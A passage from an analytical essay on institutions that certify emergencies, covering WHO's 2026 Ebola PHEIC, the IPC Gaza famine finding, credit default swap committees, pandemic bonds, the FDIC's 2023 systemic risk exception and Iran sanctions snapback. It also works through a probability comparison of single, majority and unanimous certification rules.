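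Acting quickly made WHO's statement slightly less accurate at first. The first version included a confirmed case in Kinshasa, the DRC's capital, which has many millions of people. A second test was negative, and WHO corrected the text the same day. The reasons for declaring a PHEIC didn't depend on that patient, but a reader of the first version would have thought the virus had reached a third large population.

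The committee met on 19 May and agreed with both of his conclusions. Its agreement is weaker evidence than advice beforehand would have been, since disagreeing would have meant contradicting a public announcement. Tedros had, however, waited for the committee's views before making formal temporary recommendations. He issued only "WHO advice" on 17 May and the recommendations on 22 May. In them he asked the two affected countries to monitor contacts for 21 days, screen departing travellers and consider postponing mass gatherings, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). WHO advised other countries on preparation but did not recommend that they suspend flights or refuse entry to travellers.

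| Date in 2026 | Step | Situation in the DRC |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May | Tedros declares a PHEIC | 8 confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases, 80 suspected deaths |
| 19 May | Committee's first meeting | 51 confirmed cases, almost 600 suspected cases and 139 suspected deaths by the next day |
| August | Second meeting | Rapid growth and spread to new areas |
| 17 November | Third meeting | 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths |

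In August the committee praised Uganda, which had found no new cases since 16 July, but called the growth of the epidemic in the DRC a matter of "grave concern" (WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026)). Tedros followed the committee's advice after its November meeting and kept the PHEIC in place (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026)). On 25 November WHO updated its recommendations to call for faster trials of vaccines and treatments. By then the DRC had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths (Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026)).

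Tedros was plainly right in May that the outbreak was bigger than it looked. But skipping the committee probably saved only two or three days, since it was able to meet on 19 May. Far more time had passed before anyone in Geneva had a decision to make, and a faster certifier could not have prevented that delay. IPPS describes a four-week detection gap, which arose partly because the laboratory in Ituri first used a test designed for the Zaire type, and it came back negative.

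Tedros's departure from normal practice in 2026 looks easier to defend than the one in 2022. In 2026 he declared the emergency with the agreement of the two governments that had most to lose from a declaration, and he consulted the experts within days. In 2022 he declared one after hearing from the experts, most of whom thought he should not.

### How independent the committee is

The committee depends heavily on the person it advises. The director-general appoints the roster, picks the members, decides how long they serve, supplies the evidence and proposes the recommendations. A director-general who wanted a particular answer would have many ways to get it. A majority of members opposed declaring an emergency over mpox, which is some evidence that they don't simply tell Tedros what he wants to hear, but the rules do little to guarantee that independence.

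WHO checks for conflicts of interest at every meeting. In July 2022 an ethics officer reminded members that they must disclose any personal, professional, financial, intellectual or commercial interest that might create a conflict. WHO then questioned each person present and found no conflicts. The check relies on what people disclose, and it is better at finding shares in a vaccine company than loyalty to a government. Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* raises national political interests as a significant concern.

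Affected states have a right to present their views to the committee, but they cannot ask for a postponement to prepare. At the July 2022 meeting, officials from Spain, Britain, the United States, Canada and Nigeria described their outbreaks and answered questions before the committee began its closed session. Hearing from affected states makes sense because they hold most of the evidence and will bear most of the burden. Giving an affected state a nominee on the committee goes further, because that person helps judge the state's own case. One member among 15 or so is unlikely to decide the matter, but could make a difference when opinion is close.

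The committee's deliberations are confidential. Villarreal (2022), in *Pandemics, Expertise and Deliberation at the International Level*, describes 19 people meeting behind closed doors in January 2020 to discuss the new coronavirus. WHO publishes a summary afterwards that reports disagreements without naming the members involved. The summary of the second mpox meeting did not give the numbers on each side, and the public learned of the nine-to-six split because a STAT News reporter asked Tedros about it.

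Confidentiality lets experts speak frankly about governments, including their own. But it prevents outsiders from checking whether members apply the same standard from one outbreak to the next. Publishing the count without the names would barely reduce their frankness and would at least show how divided the experts were.

### Politics, trade and the legal criteria

Scholars have long complained that the committees do not keep to the three criteria. Mullen, Potter and colleagues, in *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees* (2020), compared the official statements on nine events with the Regulations and found considerable inconsistency in how committees had applied the criteria. Eccleston-Turner and Wenham argue in *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2021) that committees increasingly weigh social, economic and political factors as well.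 They say that each time a committee does this, it makes it easier for the next one to do so, and a body meant to give technical advice gains political influence.

Trade is a complicated example because the Regulations do mention it. One of the Annex 2 questions concerns trade and travel restrictions, and Article 12 requires the director-general to assess the risk of interference with international traffic. In both places, likely disruption is a sign that an event is serious. Some committees have done the opposite and treated the disruption a declaration might cause as a reason not to declare, as one did over Ebola in 2019.

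Political considerations can also favour a declaration. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern* (2026) compares the Bundibugyo epidemic with a hantavirus outbreak the same year that did not become a PHEIC. The main difference was that hantavirus does not pass efficiently between people. But the article adds that Ebola carries great symbolic weight, and that the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 gave institutions a strong incentive to act early.

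It is unrealistic to expect anyone to ignore the effects of a declaration. The director-general seems better placed than a panel of virologists and epidemiologists to judge the political effects, because he has to deal with governments and answers to them for the result. If he did so, the committee could confine itself to the three criteria. He would then have to give his own reasons if he declined to declare an emergency when an event met them.

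WHO has changed some of its practice. The 2021 review recommended that members should not have to reach a consensus, that reports should note disagreements, and that every statement should follow one template covering the evidence, the reasons and the director-general's rationale. Dolea, who headed the unit responsible for the Regulations, reported that WHO now uses a single template and includes divergent views without saying who held them. Staff also consider whether to convene a committee each time they make a rapid risk assessment. Since the 2024 amendments, the director-general must send governments the committee's views and composition, and the evidence supporting his recommendations. These changes make it easier to see why a committee disagreed, but they don't prevent it from relying on reasons outside the criteria.

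### A second certifier in Africa

The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, can declare a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security. It did so for mpox on 13 August 2024, one day before WHO declared a second PHEIC over the disease. As at WHO, the agency's head decides after consulting a group of experts. But the condition it judges concerns the security of one continent, and the agency answers to African governments alone. Its declaration does not allow anyone to issue temporary recommendations under the International Health Regulations.

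*From PHEIC to PHECs* presents the continental declaration as a way for Africa to reclaim some control over health security, and notes that critics have often questioned who sits on WHO's committees and how they deliberate. There is also a practical argument for having two certifiers. An outbreak that threatens several African countries may look less urgent to a global panel, and either certifier can declare an emergency if the other hesitates.

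If WHO and Africa CDC disagree, donors and governments can follow whichever verdict suits them. In May 2026 WHO acted first, while Africa CDC was still consulting its experts. Their counts of suspected cases in Ituri already differed, with Africa CDC reporting 336 as of 17 May and WHO 246 the day before. Such a gap is normal when an outbreak is growing and reports arrive late, and it would not have changed the decision here. In a more borderline outbreak, two agencies working from different counts could easily reach opposite conclusions.

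## Technical panels and numerical triggers

None of WHO's three criteria for a PHEIC contains a number, which leaves its experts plenty of room to disagree about what counts as extraordinary. To limit such disagreement, a drafter can write the trigger as a measurement, or as a definition so detailed that applying it seems to require little judgment. Famine monitors, derivatives traders and the World Bank have all tried this, but people still had to make difficult decisions, mostly about evidence.

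### Three thresholds for famine

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) is a five-step scale that UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use to grade hunger. An area in the fifth phase is in famine. Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025) gives three thresholds:

- At least 20 percent of households have an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30 percent of children under five are acutely malnourished.
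- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

The deaths counted towards a famine classification must result from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease, according to FEWS NET (2024), a famine warning network that the US government set up. One high figure is not enough to classify a famine. In October 2026 child malnutrition was above the famine threshold in two camps in South Darfur, Sudan, but IRC's *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks* still described a growing risk of famine.

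A classification triggers no formal response, as Dawn's *How global hunger monitor determines famine* (2025) points out, though it attracts attention. In Searle's terms it is almost purely a report. The route to one has four steps:

1. Analysts from agencies that work on the country classify each area.
2. The IPC's central office calls in the Famine Review Committee if the analysts find famine or cannot agree. It can also do so because its own staff see evidence above the thresholds, or because a partner organisation asks.
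3. A preparation team checks the data. As far as possible, its members took no part in the original analysis.
4. The committee, a small group of independent specialists in food and nutrition, endorses or rejects the classification and publishes its reasons.

### Gaza, August 2025

The IPC Famine Review Committee began reviewing Gaza on 4 August 2025 and published its finding on 22 August. In *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025), it found that famine was occurring in Gaza Governorate, which includes Gaza City, and would probably spread to two governorates further south by the end of September. The committee had reviewed Gaza four times before without finding famine.

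The analysts had put Gaza Governorate in "at least" the fourth phase because they could not reach a conclusion on deaths. The committee exists to check other people's classifications, but here it made the judgment on deaths itself, inferring that the threshold had been passed. It called the result "famine with reasonable evidence", a category that requires direct evidence for two of the three thresholds (FEWS NET, 2025).

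| Threshold | What the committee had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Food | A phone survey in July, in which 36 percent of respondents in the governorate reported very severe hunger | Agreement with a second survey |
| Malnutrition | Arm measurements of children at clinics and feeding programmes | A random survey, and any data on weight for height |
| Deaths | Health ministry reports of 240 deaths from malnutrition across Gaza by 15 August | A survey covering July and August |

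The 30 percent threshold for malnutrition applies to rates based on children's weight and height. Nobody had such data for Gaza, so the committee used upper arm circumference, which can be measured with only a tape. The IPC's threshold for that measure is 15 percent, but a figure above it can mean either the fourth or the fifth phase. Analysts must decide which by considering other evidence, including how the two measures relate locally. The committee looked at nine surveys from the Middle East, in which the median malnutrition rate by weight for height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm circumference. Dividing 30 percent by 1.9 gives about 16 percent, close to the standard 15 percent threshold.

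AFP (2025) reported on 27 August that Israel had demanded an immediate retraction of the IPC's Gaza famine report. An official warned that Israel would lobby donor countries to cut the IPC's funding, according to *Israel accuses UN-backed Gaza famine report of political manipulation, demands withdrawal* (Lachter, 2025). In September, Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and COGAT, the Israeli military agency that coordinates aid to Gaza, published the full case in *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025). Much of the document concerns technical choices, and its objections to them deserve an answer.

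Using the same Middle Eastern data, COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calculated the ratio as 1.3 instead of 1.9, which would put the famine threshold at about 23 percent. The IPC Famine Review Committee replied in December, in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), that different ways of calculating such a ratio can give different results, and it kept its own. The choice of an average can therefore move the threshold by about eight percentage points. If malnutrition was doubling every four weeks, as the committee estimated, it would have risen from 15 to 23 percent in about two and a half weeks, and the dispute would mostly be about timing. But Israel also denied that malnutrition was rising, and if that is correct, the choice of ratio determines whether the threshold was reached.

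Israel and the committee also disagreed about which way the sample was biased. Israel argued that children at hospitals and feeding programmes are more likely to be malnourished than others. The committee accepted that this could happen but thought other biases were stronger, because many screenings left out children already under treatment and many of the children measured were receiving extra food. Both arguments are plausible, and only a random survey could settle the matter.

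The committee handled the data less well. Its report printed figures for about 7,500 children, although a larger July dataset already existed, covering more than 15,700, of whom 12.2 percent were malnourished, below the threshold. By Israel's account, the committee admitted on 30 August that it had instead used a later dataset, received on 12 August. In December the committee said that the database changes almost daily and that the differences had not affected any classification. Even if that is right, readers of the August report could not check the finding against its printed numbers.

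On food, Israel objected that a second July survey had found only 12 percent in very severe hunger, which is below the 20 percent threshold. The committee relied mainly on the other survey, whose result was above the threshold, and recommended checking whether different organisations had translated the hunger questions into Arabic the same way.

The evidence on deaths is the weakest part of the finding. Israel calculated that famine in Gaza City alone should have killed 100 to 200 people a day, while the health ministry was reporting about six deaths a day from malnutrition in the whole territory. The committee answered that hospitals miss people who die at home, that officials may record a wound as the cause of death when hunger prevented recovery, and that a lack of data doesn't show a lack of deaths. These are good reasons to think the count was too low, but they don't establish that it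 was too low by a factor of about twenty. The committee therefore had to estimate, rather than measure, whether deaths had reached the threshold of two in 10,000, based on what usually follows when malnutrition rises this fast. This was reasonable, because a certifier that waits for a full count of the dead will declare late, as in Somalia in 2011.

Israel also accused members of the committee of political bias. The committee had used the same 15 percent threshold in all five of its reviews and placed malnutrition in the fifth phase only in the last, which is some evidence that the result was not predetermined. In December 2025, after a ceasefire, the IPC reported that it had detected no famine in Gaza, and COGAT rejected that report too, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

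### Credit default swaps: the traders decide

A credit default swap works much like insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays premiums, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as bankruptcy or a forced restructuring of its debt. The buyer need not have lent the borrower anything. Until 2009 each buyer normally had to notify its own seller and cite public evidence of the event. Many firms were buyers in some contracts and sellers in others, so one dispute could hold up a chain of payments.

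Five regional Determinations Committees now decide such questions for everyone who trades on standard terms. A trader submits a question, and if enough members agree to take it up, the committee establishes the facts and applies the contract's definitions to them. If it finds a credit event, it usually holds an auction to see what the borrower's debt is still worth, and sellers pay the difference between that price and its face value.

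Each committee has 15 voting seats, ten for banks that deal in the swaps and five for investment firms, according to the industry's trade association, ISDA (2016). A finding that a credit event has occurred needs 80 percent of the votes. If neither side reaches 80 percent, the question goes to three independent people with relevant experience, who hear both sides and make a binding decision. This had happened four times by April 2024, according to *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), an independent review that ISDA commissioned.

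The best-known case is Greece. In early 2012 the Greek government asked private bondholders to exchange their bonds for new securities with less than half the face value. On 1 March the International Swaps and Derivatives Association's committee for Europe unanimously found that no credit event had yet occurred. Greece had already passed a law that let a large majority of bondholders bind the rest, and on 9 March it announced that it would use the law. The committee unanimously declared a credit event the same day. The auction later set a price of 21.5 percent of face value, so sellers of credit default swaps owed buyers the other 78.5 percent.

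It had been clear for months that Greece could not pay in full. But the trigger required losses to be forced on bondholders, so a loss they accepted voluntarily did not count, however large. Critics thought this made the swaps poor protection. The 2024 review said that members may consider a definition's commercial purpose and background as well as its wording. But it opposed letting them go beyond the definitions to weigh "market expectations" or the good of the market, because their decisions would then be hard to predict. That seems right for a contract that thousands of strangers trade, though it means a borrower and its advisers can plan around the definition.

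The committees are fairly quick. They received 142 questions in the five years before the review and answered about 57 percent of them within 30 days, although a few took several months. They may use only information that is public or that they can publish. The review accepted that a credit event may therefore occur without the committees being able to confirm it.

Their independence is a bigger problem, because a member's firm may gain or lose money depending on the answer. The legal scholar Dan Awrey, whom the review quotes, warned that dealers might "vote their book". According to GlobalCapital's *Do Credit Event Decisions Need Conflict Of Interest Guidelines?*, the association's early defence was that members vote publicly and need a supermajority. Since 2016 members have also had to make formal commitments about managing conflicts. Most of the regulators the reviewers interviewed still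 named conflicts of interest as their main concern, and said their inaction so far did not mean they were content.

The reviewers found no widespread view that the committees often decide wrongly, but they did not examine individual decisions, and nine of the organisations they consulted were committee members. Adding more investment firms would not solve the problem of conflicts of interest, because investors are more likely than dealers to have bet in one direction. Fewer firms want to serve anyway, and in April 2024 most of the committees had only nine banks and three investors. The review suggested adding up to three independent members, such as retired judges, or letting a committee refer hard questions to an independent panel.

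Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024) reports that market participants supported most of the proposed changes. O'Malia's *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025) announced that the determinations committees had voted in July 2025 to create a separate governance committee. The draft charter in ISDA's *DC Governance Committee Charter Public Consultation* would let the new committee change the rules but give it no say in individual decisions. This separation is useful because in 2020 the determinations committees' members themselves voted on an amendment to the rules for outside review. A conflict of interest remains, however, because firms with money at stake can still vote on whether a borrower has defaulted.

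### Pandemic bonds: a formula decides

The World Bank removed discretion almost entirely from the bonds it issued in July 2017. Investors put up $320 million and received high interest. If a pandemic met certain conditions, they would lose some or all of their money, and it would go to a fund for the world's poorest countries. A contractor, the risk-modelling firm AIR Worldwide, calculated whether the conditions were met:

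- **Waiting period.** Twelve weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak.
- **Size.** Confirmed cases and deaths had to reach set minimums. For Ebola, the smallest payout required 250 deaths.
- **Spread.** At least 20 people had to die in a second country.
- **Growth.** Cases had to be rising in the countries that borrow from the World Bank. AIR compared one two-week period with the one before, and if the test failed it moved forward a week and tried again, according to Artemis, a news service on insurance-linked investments.

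An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because almost all of the deaths were in that one country. The payout depended more on where people died than on how many died, because the facility was meant for cross-border outbreaks.

COVID-19 met every condition, eventually:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | China reports the outbreak |
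| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares a PHEIC |
| 23 March | The 12-week wait ends |
| 31 March | The last condition is met |
| 17 April | AIR reports that all conditions have been met |
| 27 April | The fund allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| Mid-May | Payment due |

Cases and deaths had passed the required minimums long before the waiting period ended, according to Artemis. AIR's first calculation after the period ended did not trigger a payout. Although the formula was published, investors had disagreed beforehand about what the result would be, Gulf Times reported. The World Bank later gave 31 March as the date all conditions were met, according to Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*, more than two weeks before AIR reported it.

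Reported cases in the poorest countries rose more than sevenfold before anyone allocated the money, from 4,653 when the conditions were met to 35,195 by 24 April, according to the World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020). Bondholders lost $132.5 million (The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020)), and related swap contracts supplied the rest of the payout.

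With a formula, nobody could lobby AIR to find or overlook an emergency, and investors could estimate their risk in advance. But the waiting period alone took up more than half the time between the first report of the outbreak and the payment. It presumably protected investors from paying for outbreaks that soon faded, and it made poor countries wait longer for the money. WHO's director-general, who had no formula, had declared an emergency two months before the bonds' conditions were met. Bonds tied to his declaration could have paid much sooner, though their investors would have depended on one official's judgment. The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021.

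### When the measured party controls the data

The designers of the pandemic bonds also used discretion, but they did so in 2017, when they chose the conditions and the data. The famine committee had to make some of the same choices during the crisis, while a government disputed each one. Deciding early helps because nobody yet knows whom a choice will favour, but it also means choosing data without knowing what will be available.

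The three systems treat missing data very differently:

| | Famine | Credit default swaps | Pandemic bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies the trigger | Independent specialists | Banks and investors | A contractor with a formula |
| Evidence they may use | Anything relevant, weighed together | Public or publishable information | Reported cases and deaths |
| If evidence is missing | They infer one threshold or leave the area unclassified | No credit event | No payout |

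Under the bonds' rule, a country that tested few people looked the same as one with a small outbreak, because both had few confirmed cases. A government that feared losing trade could have delayed a payout by not testing, even though the money was meant for countries like it.

In Gaza, Israel controlled who could enter and also disputed the quality of the evidence that others managed to collect. Alex de Waal, a scholar of famine, told the BBC that Israel "won't permit humanitarian data collection and then complains about the quality of the data". Aid organisations had planned a representative household survey during the ceasefire of early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out. Both sides in the war also supplied figures. The count of malnutrition deaths came from a health ministry run by Hamas, and the committee's figures on food deliveries came partly from Israel's COGAT.

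The committee thought that conditions in the neighboring governorate of North Gaza were as bad as in Gaza City or worse. It left North Gaza unclassified because it had too little evidence, as the July phone survey had reached only 94 households there. Strict data requirements can therefore prevent a panel from certifying an emergency where access is worst, and they give a party that fears a finding a reason to keep surveyors out.

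One remedy is to count a refusal of access as evidence against the party that refuses. That would remove the incentive to refuse, but war can make a survey impossible without anyone intending it, and the rule would then produce false alarms. It seems safer to agree in advance which substitute evidence will count and how to convert it. The IPC had partly done this. It already had the 15 percent threshold for arm measurements, and its 2019 manual added more detailed rules for areas with limited humanitarian access. But analysts still had to work out how arm measurements related locally to the measure they replaced, which became one of the main points of dispute.

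A party being assessed can also change the result if it controls the conditions being measured as well as the data. The IPC Famine Review Committee described a cycle in Gaza in which restrictions on supplies drove up malnutrition, the IPC issued a warning, more food came in for a while, and the restrictions then returned. A warning that brings in food does some good even if the predicted famine never arrives. But a government can also use a published threshold to work out how much relief is enough to stay below it. The committee feared that short improvements would delay a larger response and leave people weaker when supplies fell again.

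## Requiring several signatures, or letting one party act alone

A drafter has to decide how many certifiers must agree, however good the evidence. American banking law requires two boards and a cabinet secretary to approve before the government can protect all of a failed bank's depositors at extra cost. By contrast, a UN resolution on Iran's nuclear programme let any one of several governments start the return of sanctions by sending a letter.

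### Banks: two boards and a secretary

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures American bank deposits up to $250,000. When a bank fails, the FDIC must normally choose the method that costs its insurance fund least, and it may not cover larger deposits if that would add to the fund's losses. In 1991 Congress created the systemic risk exception for failures that threaten the wider economy. It works like this:

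1. At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board recommend the exception in writing.
2. At least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board, which heads the central bank, do the same.
3. The Treasury Secretary consults the president.
4. The Secretary determines that the least-cost rule would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, and that using the exception would avoid or reduce the harm.

When both boards are full, an exception to the least-cost rule requires ten people to agree: four of the five FDIC directors, five of the seven Federal Reserve governors and the Treasury Secretary. If either board or the Secretary does not agree, the rule still applies. The certifiers must also forecast what would happen to other banks if the failing bank's large depositors lost money.

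Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023 after a run. About 88 percent of its deposits were uninsured. FDIC and Federal Reserve staff began work on the exception on Saturday. On Sunday, New York's regulator closed Signature Bank, and the boards of both agencies voted unanimously to recommend the exception for the two banks. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved it that day after consulting President Joe Biden. Depositors could withdraw all their money on Monday, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement* (2023).

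The signatories moved fast partly because they worked together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in April 2023 that staff at the two agencies had exchanged drafts of their recommendations. Tetrick (2023) wrote on the Sunday, in a staff memorandum for the FDIC's board titled *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation*, that the Federal Reserve expected to make a comparable recommendation and that the Secretary expected to agree.

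The memorandum also included a request for the exception to cover a third bank, First Republic, which the final determinations left out. The omission doesn't show that a certifier refused, because since 2010 the exception has applied only to a bank that the FDIC is winding up, and First Republic stayed open until it failed seven weeks later.

### What the auditors could and could not tell

GAO must review every use of the exception. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) appeared 22 months after the decision and concluded that the FDIC's actions had "likely helped prevent further financial instability". Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed in the first week and stabilised in the second. But the Federal Reserve had announced an emergency lending programme on the same Sunday, and GAO could not separate its effects from those of the FDIC's actions.

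Some figures were also less alarming than one might expect. Financial conditions stayed looser than their average since 1971, and expected stock market volatility rose less than it had several times in 2022. Either the danger was smaller than officials thought, or they acted before it could grow. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards, and the audit did not determine which was true.

By mid-2024, the estimated cost of protecting the uninsured depositors was $19.2 billion, which the FDIC is recovering through a special charge on banks. The research that GAO reviewed also suggests such rescues encourage banks and depositors to be less careful.

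The law requires GAO to audit only determinations that a Secretary makes, so GAO need not audit a board's decision not to recommend the exception. Requiring several signatures makes it more likely that a real emergency will go uncertified, and GAO has no duty to look for such cases.

### Iran: one letter and thirty days

In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the UN's sanctions but included a "snapback" clause. Any state in the deal could trigger the clause by notifying the Council of an issue that the state "believes constitutes significant non-performance". The sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

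Normally any of the Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions. Under this clause, the vote was on continuing the relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Sievers and Daws (2021) report that diplomats called this "reversing the power of the veto". Britain, France or the United States could send the notice and then veto any attempt to continue the relief. The clause required only that the notifying state believe Iran was in breach, whether or not it was.

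The United States was the first to try to restore the sanctions, on 20 August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the deal. Craft (2020) argued in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* that Resolution 2231 listed the United States as a participant, that it did not require a participant to be a current one, and that no government could change the Council's text by leaving a separate political deal. Thirteen of the 15 Council members wrote to oppose this, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it could take no further action without consensus, and Niger took the same position when its presidency began in September. Washington declared the sanctions restored anyway, but almost nobody else accepted this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

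The American reading of the text was defensible. But when a rule lets one party act alone, someone still has to decide who counts as a party, and Resolution 2231 did not assign that decision to anyone. The Security Council's presidents ended up making it by declining to act.

Britain, France and Germany, which had rejected the American notice, sent their own on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief received four of the nine votes it needed, with nine against and two abstentions (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Nine votes would also have been enough to impose sanctions in the ordinary way if Russia and China could not have vetoed them. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief for six months failed by the same margin,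 and the UN's secretariat treats the sanctions as back in force since 27 September.

Russia and China do not accept that the three European governments restored UN sanctions on Iran. Russia called the three "chronic violators" of the nuclear deal. Some critics of the American notice had similarly argued in 2020 that a state in breach of the deal cannot use its rights under it. That objection seems weaker against the European governments, which never left the deal. Russia and China now hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the subject is therefore off the Security Council's agenda.

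The disagreement has affected oversight of the sanctions. In September 2026 the committee that should oversee them had no chair and no panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). A week after that report, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that 11 members had supported (Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026)). The drafters of 2015 had ensured that a veto could not protect Iran once a state certified a breach, but they had not prevented vetoes of the panel that would monitor the sanctions.

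Letting one state act alone did not make certification quick either. France told the Council that Iran had stopped implementing its commitments in 2019, six years before the notice. Iran denies any breach, and China blames the American withdrawal. The three European governments began the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020, then extended it without a deadline. In 2025 they offered to delay the sanctions if Iran cooperated with inspectors, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. A government that can certify a breach alone can also bargain with the threat of doing so, which gives it a reason to wait.

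### Three certifiers and three rules

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, compares organisations in which any one unit can approve a project with organisations in which every level must approve it. The first kind accepts more good projects but also more bad ones.

The same reasoning applies to emergencies. Suppose each of three certifiers recognises a real emergency 80 percent of the time and raises a false alarm 10 percent of the time, and that their errors are independent, so one certifier's mistake doesn't change the chance that another will make it.

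- **Any one suffices.** The group misses a real emergency only if all three miss it, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. It therefore detects 99.2 percent. When there is no emergency, all three must stay silent to avoid a false alarm, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The false alarm rate is the remaining 27.1 percent.
- **Two must agree.** Exactly two can recognise the emergency in three ways, which gives 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. Adding the 0.512 chance that all three do gives 89.6 percent. For false alarms the same sum is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8 percent.
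- **All must agree.** Detection is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent, and the false alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent.

Requiring two of three certifiers to agree produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed emergencies than relying on a single certifier. The choice among the three rules depends on how much harm each kind of error does and how rare real emergencies are. If only one suspected emergency in 20 is real, about 84 percent of declarations will be false alarms when any one of the three certifiers can act alone, compared with 37 percent when two must agree and 4 percent when all three must.

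### Certifiers who share evidence or interests

These figures depend heavily on the certifiers judging independently. If all three rely on the same report and draw the same conclusion from it, every rule performs the same as a single certifier, with 80 percent detection and 10 percent false alarms. The table also shows a case in between, in which they follow one shared judgment half the time and judge independently the other half.

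| Rule | Independent: detection | Independent: false alarms | Half shared: detection | Half shared: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 99.2% | 27.1% | 89.6% | 18.6% |
| Two must agree | 89.6% | 2.8% | 84.8% | 6.4% |
| All must agree | 51.2% | 0.1% | 65.6% | 5.1% |

Sharing makes a unanimity rule much less effective at preventing false alarms, which is its one strength. The false alarm rate rises about fiftyfold, although the group also misses fewer real emergencies. When any one certifier can act alone, sharing weakens detection instead, because a second or third certifier adds less.

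The two boards in March 2023 were far from independent. Their staffs exchanged drafts and gathered information from banks together, and the FDIC's chairman told Yellen that his agency had "consulted and concurs" with the Federal Reserve (Gruenberg (2023), in *Signature Bank*). Treasury staff did some separate analysis, using banks' public filings and conversations with outsiders. Some of those outsiders represented the venture capital industry, whose companies had money in Silicon Valley Bank. The unanimous votes are therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be. But pooling information may have led to a better judgment than any agency would have reached alone, and a weekend left little time for three separate investigations.

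Certifiers can also make the same mistake because they have the same incentives. The Federal Reserve had been Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor, and the FDIC had been Signature's. GAO found that the FDIC had lacked urgency in dealing with Signature's long-standing problems. Both agencies would have faced severe criticism if the runs had spread, while other banks would pay for the rescue. This gave all the signatories a reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed emergency, though it doesn't mean that anyone acted in bad faith. Requiring another bank regulator's signature would not have removed that incentive.

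### How a unanimity rule changes votes

The calculation also assumes that certifiers report what they see, however many signatures are required. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer questioned this in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), a paper about juries. Under unanimity, one member's vote affects the result only if everyone else has voted yes. A member with doubts may reason that if her vote matters, the others must have seen something she missed, and so vote yes too.

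In the example of the three certifiers, suppose that a real emergency and a scare are equally likely beforehand, and that everyone considers certifying a scare as bad as missing an emergency. A certifier is eight times as likely to see an emergency when there is one (80 percent against 10), so two honest signatures favour an emergency by 64 to 1. The third certifier saw nothing, which is four and a half times as likely when there is no emergency (90 percent against 20). Her evidence lowers the odds to about 14 to 1, which still favour an emergency strongly enough that she should sign.

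If everyone reasons this way, each signature is weaker evidence of an emergency. In equilibrium, a certifier who saw nothing signs about a third of the time. The group then detects 66 percent of real emergencies and raises false alarms 6.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent if everyone reported honestly. If only two of the three signatures are required, each certifier does best by reporting honestly, and the group detects 89.6 percent of real emergencies and raises false alarms 2.8 percent of the time. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found that unanimity can convict more innocent defendants than a majority rule does, and that making the jury larger doesn't remove the problem.

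Their model leaves out discussion before the vote, which could let a doubtful member find out what the others know. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), by Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, found that many people did vote against their own evidence under unanimity, but their groups made fewer false convictions than under majority rule. So the effect on individual votes looks real, but the claim that unanimity produces more false alarms is less certain.

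An FDIC director in March 2023 would have had good reason to think this way after reading that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury expected to agree. But those two may have been relying on the FDIC, so each body's confidence may have rested partly on the others'. Agencies could reduce this risk by sharing their data immediately but withholding their conclusions until each has written down its own.

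## False alarms, missed alarms and delay

How sure a certifier needs to be before declaring an emergency depends on how much harm a false alarm would do and how much a missed alarm would do. A simple formula relates these two harms to the probability of an emergency.

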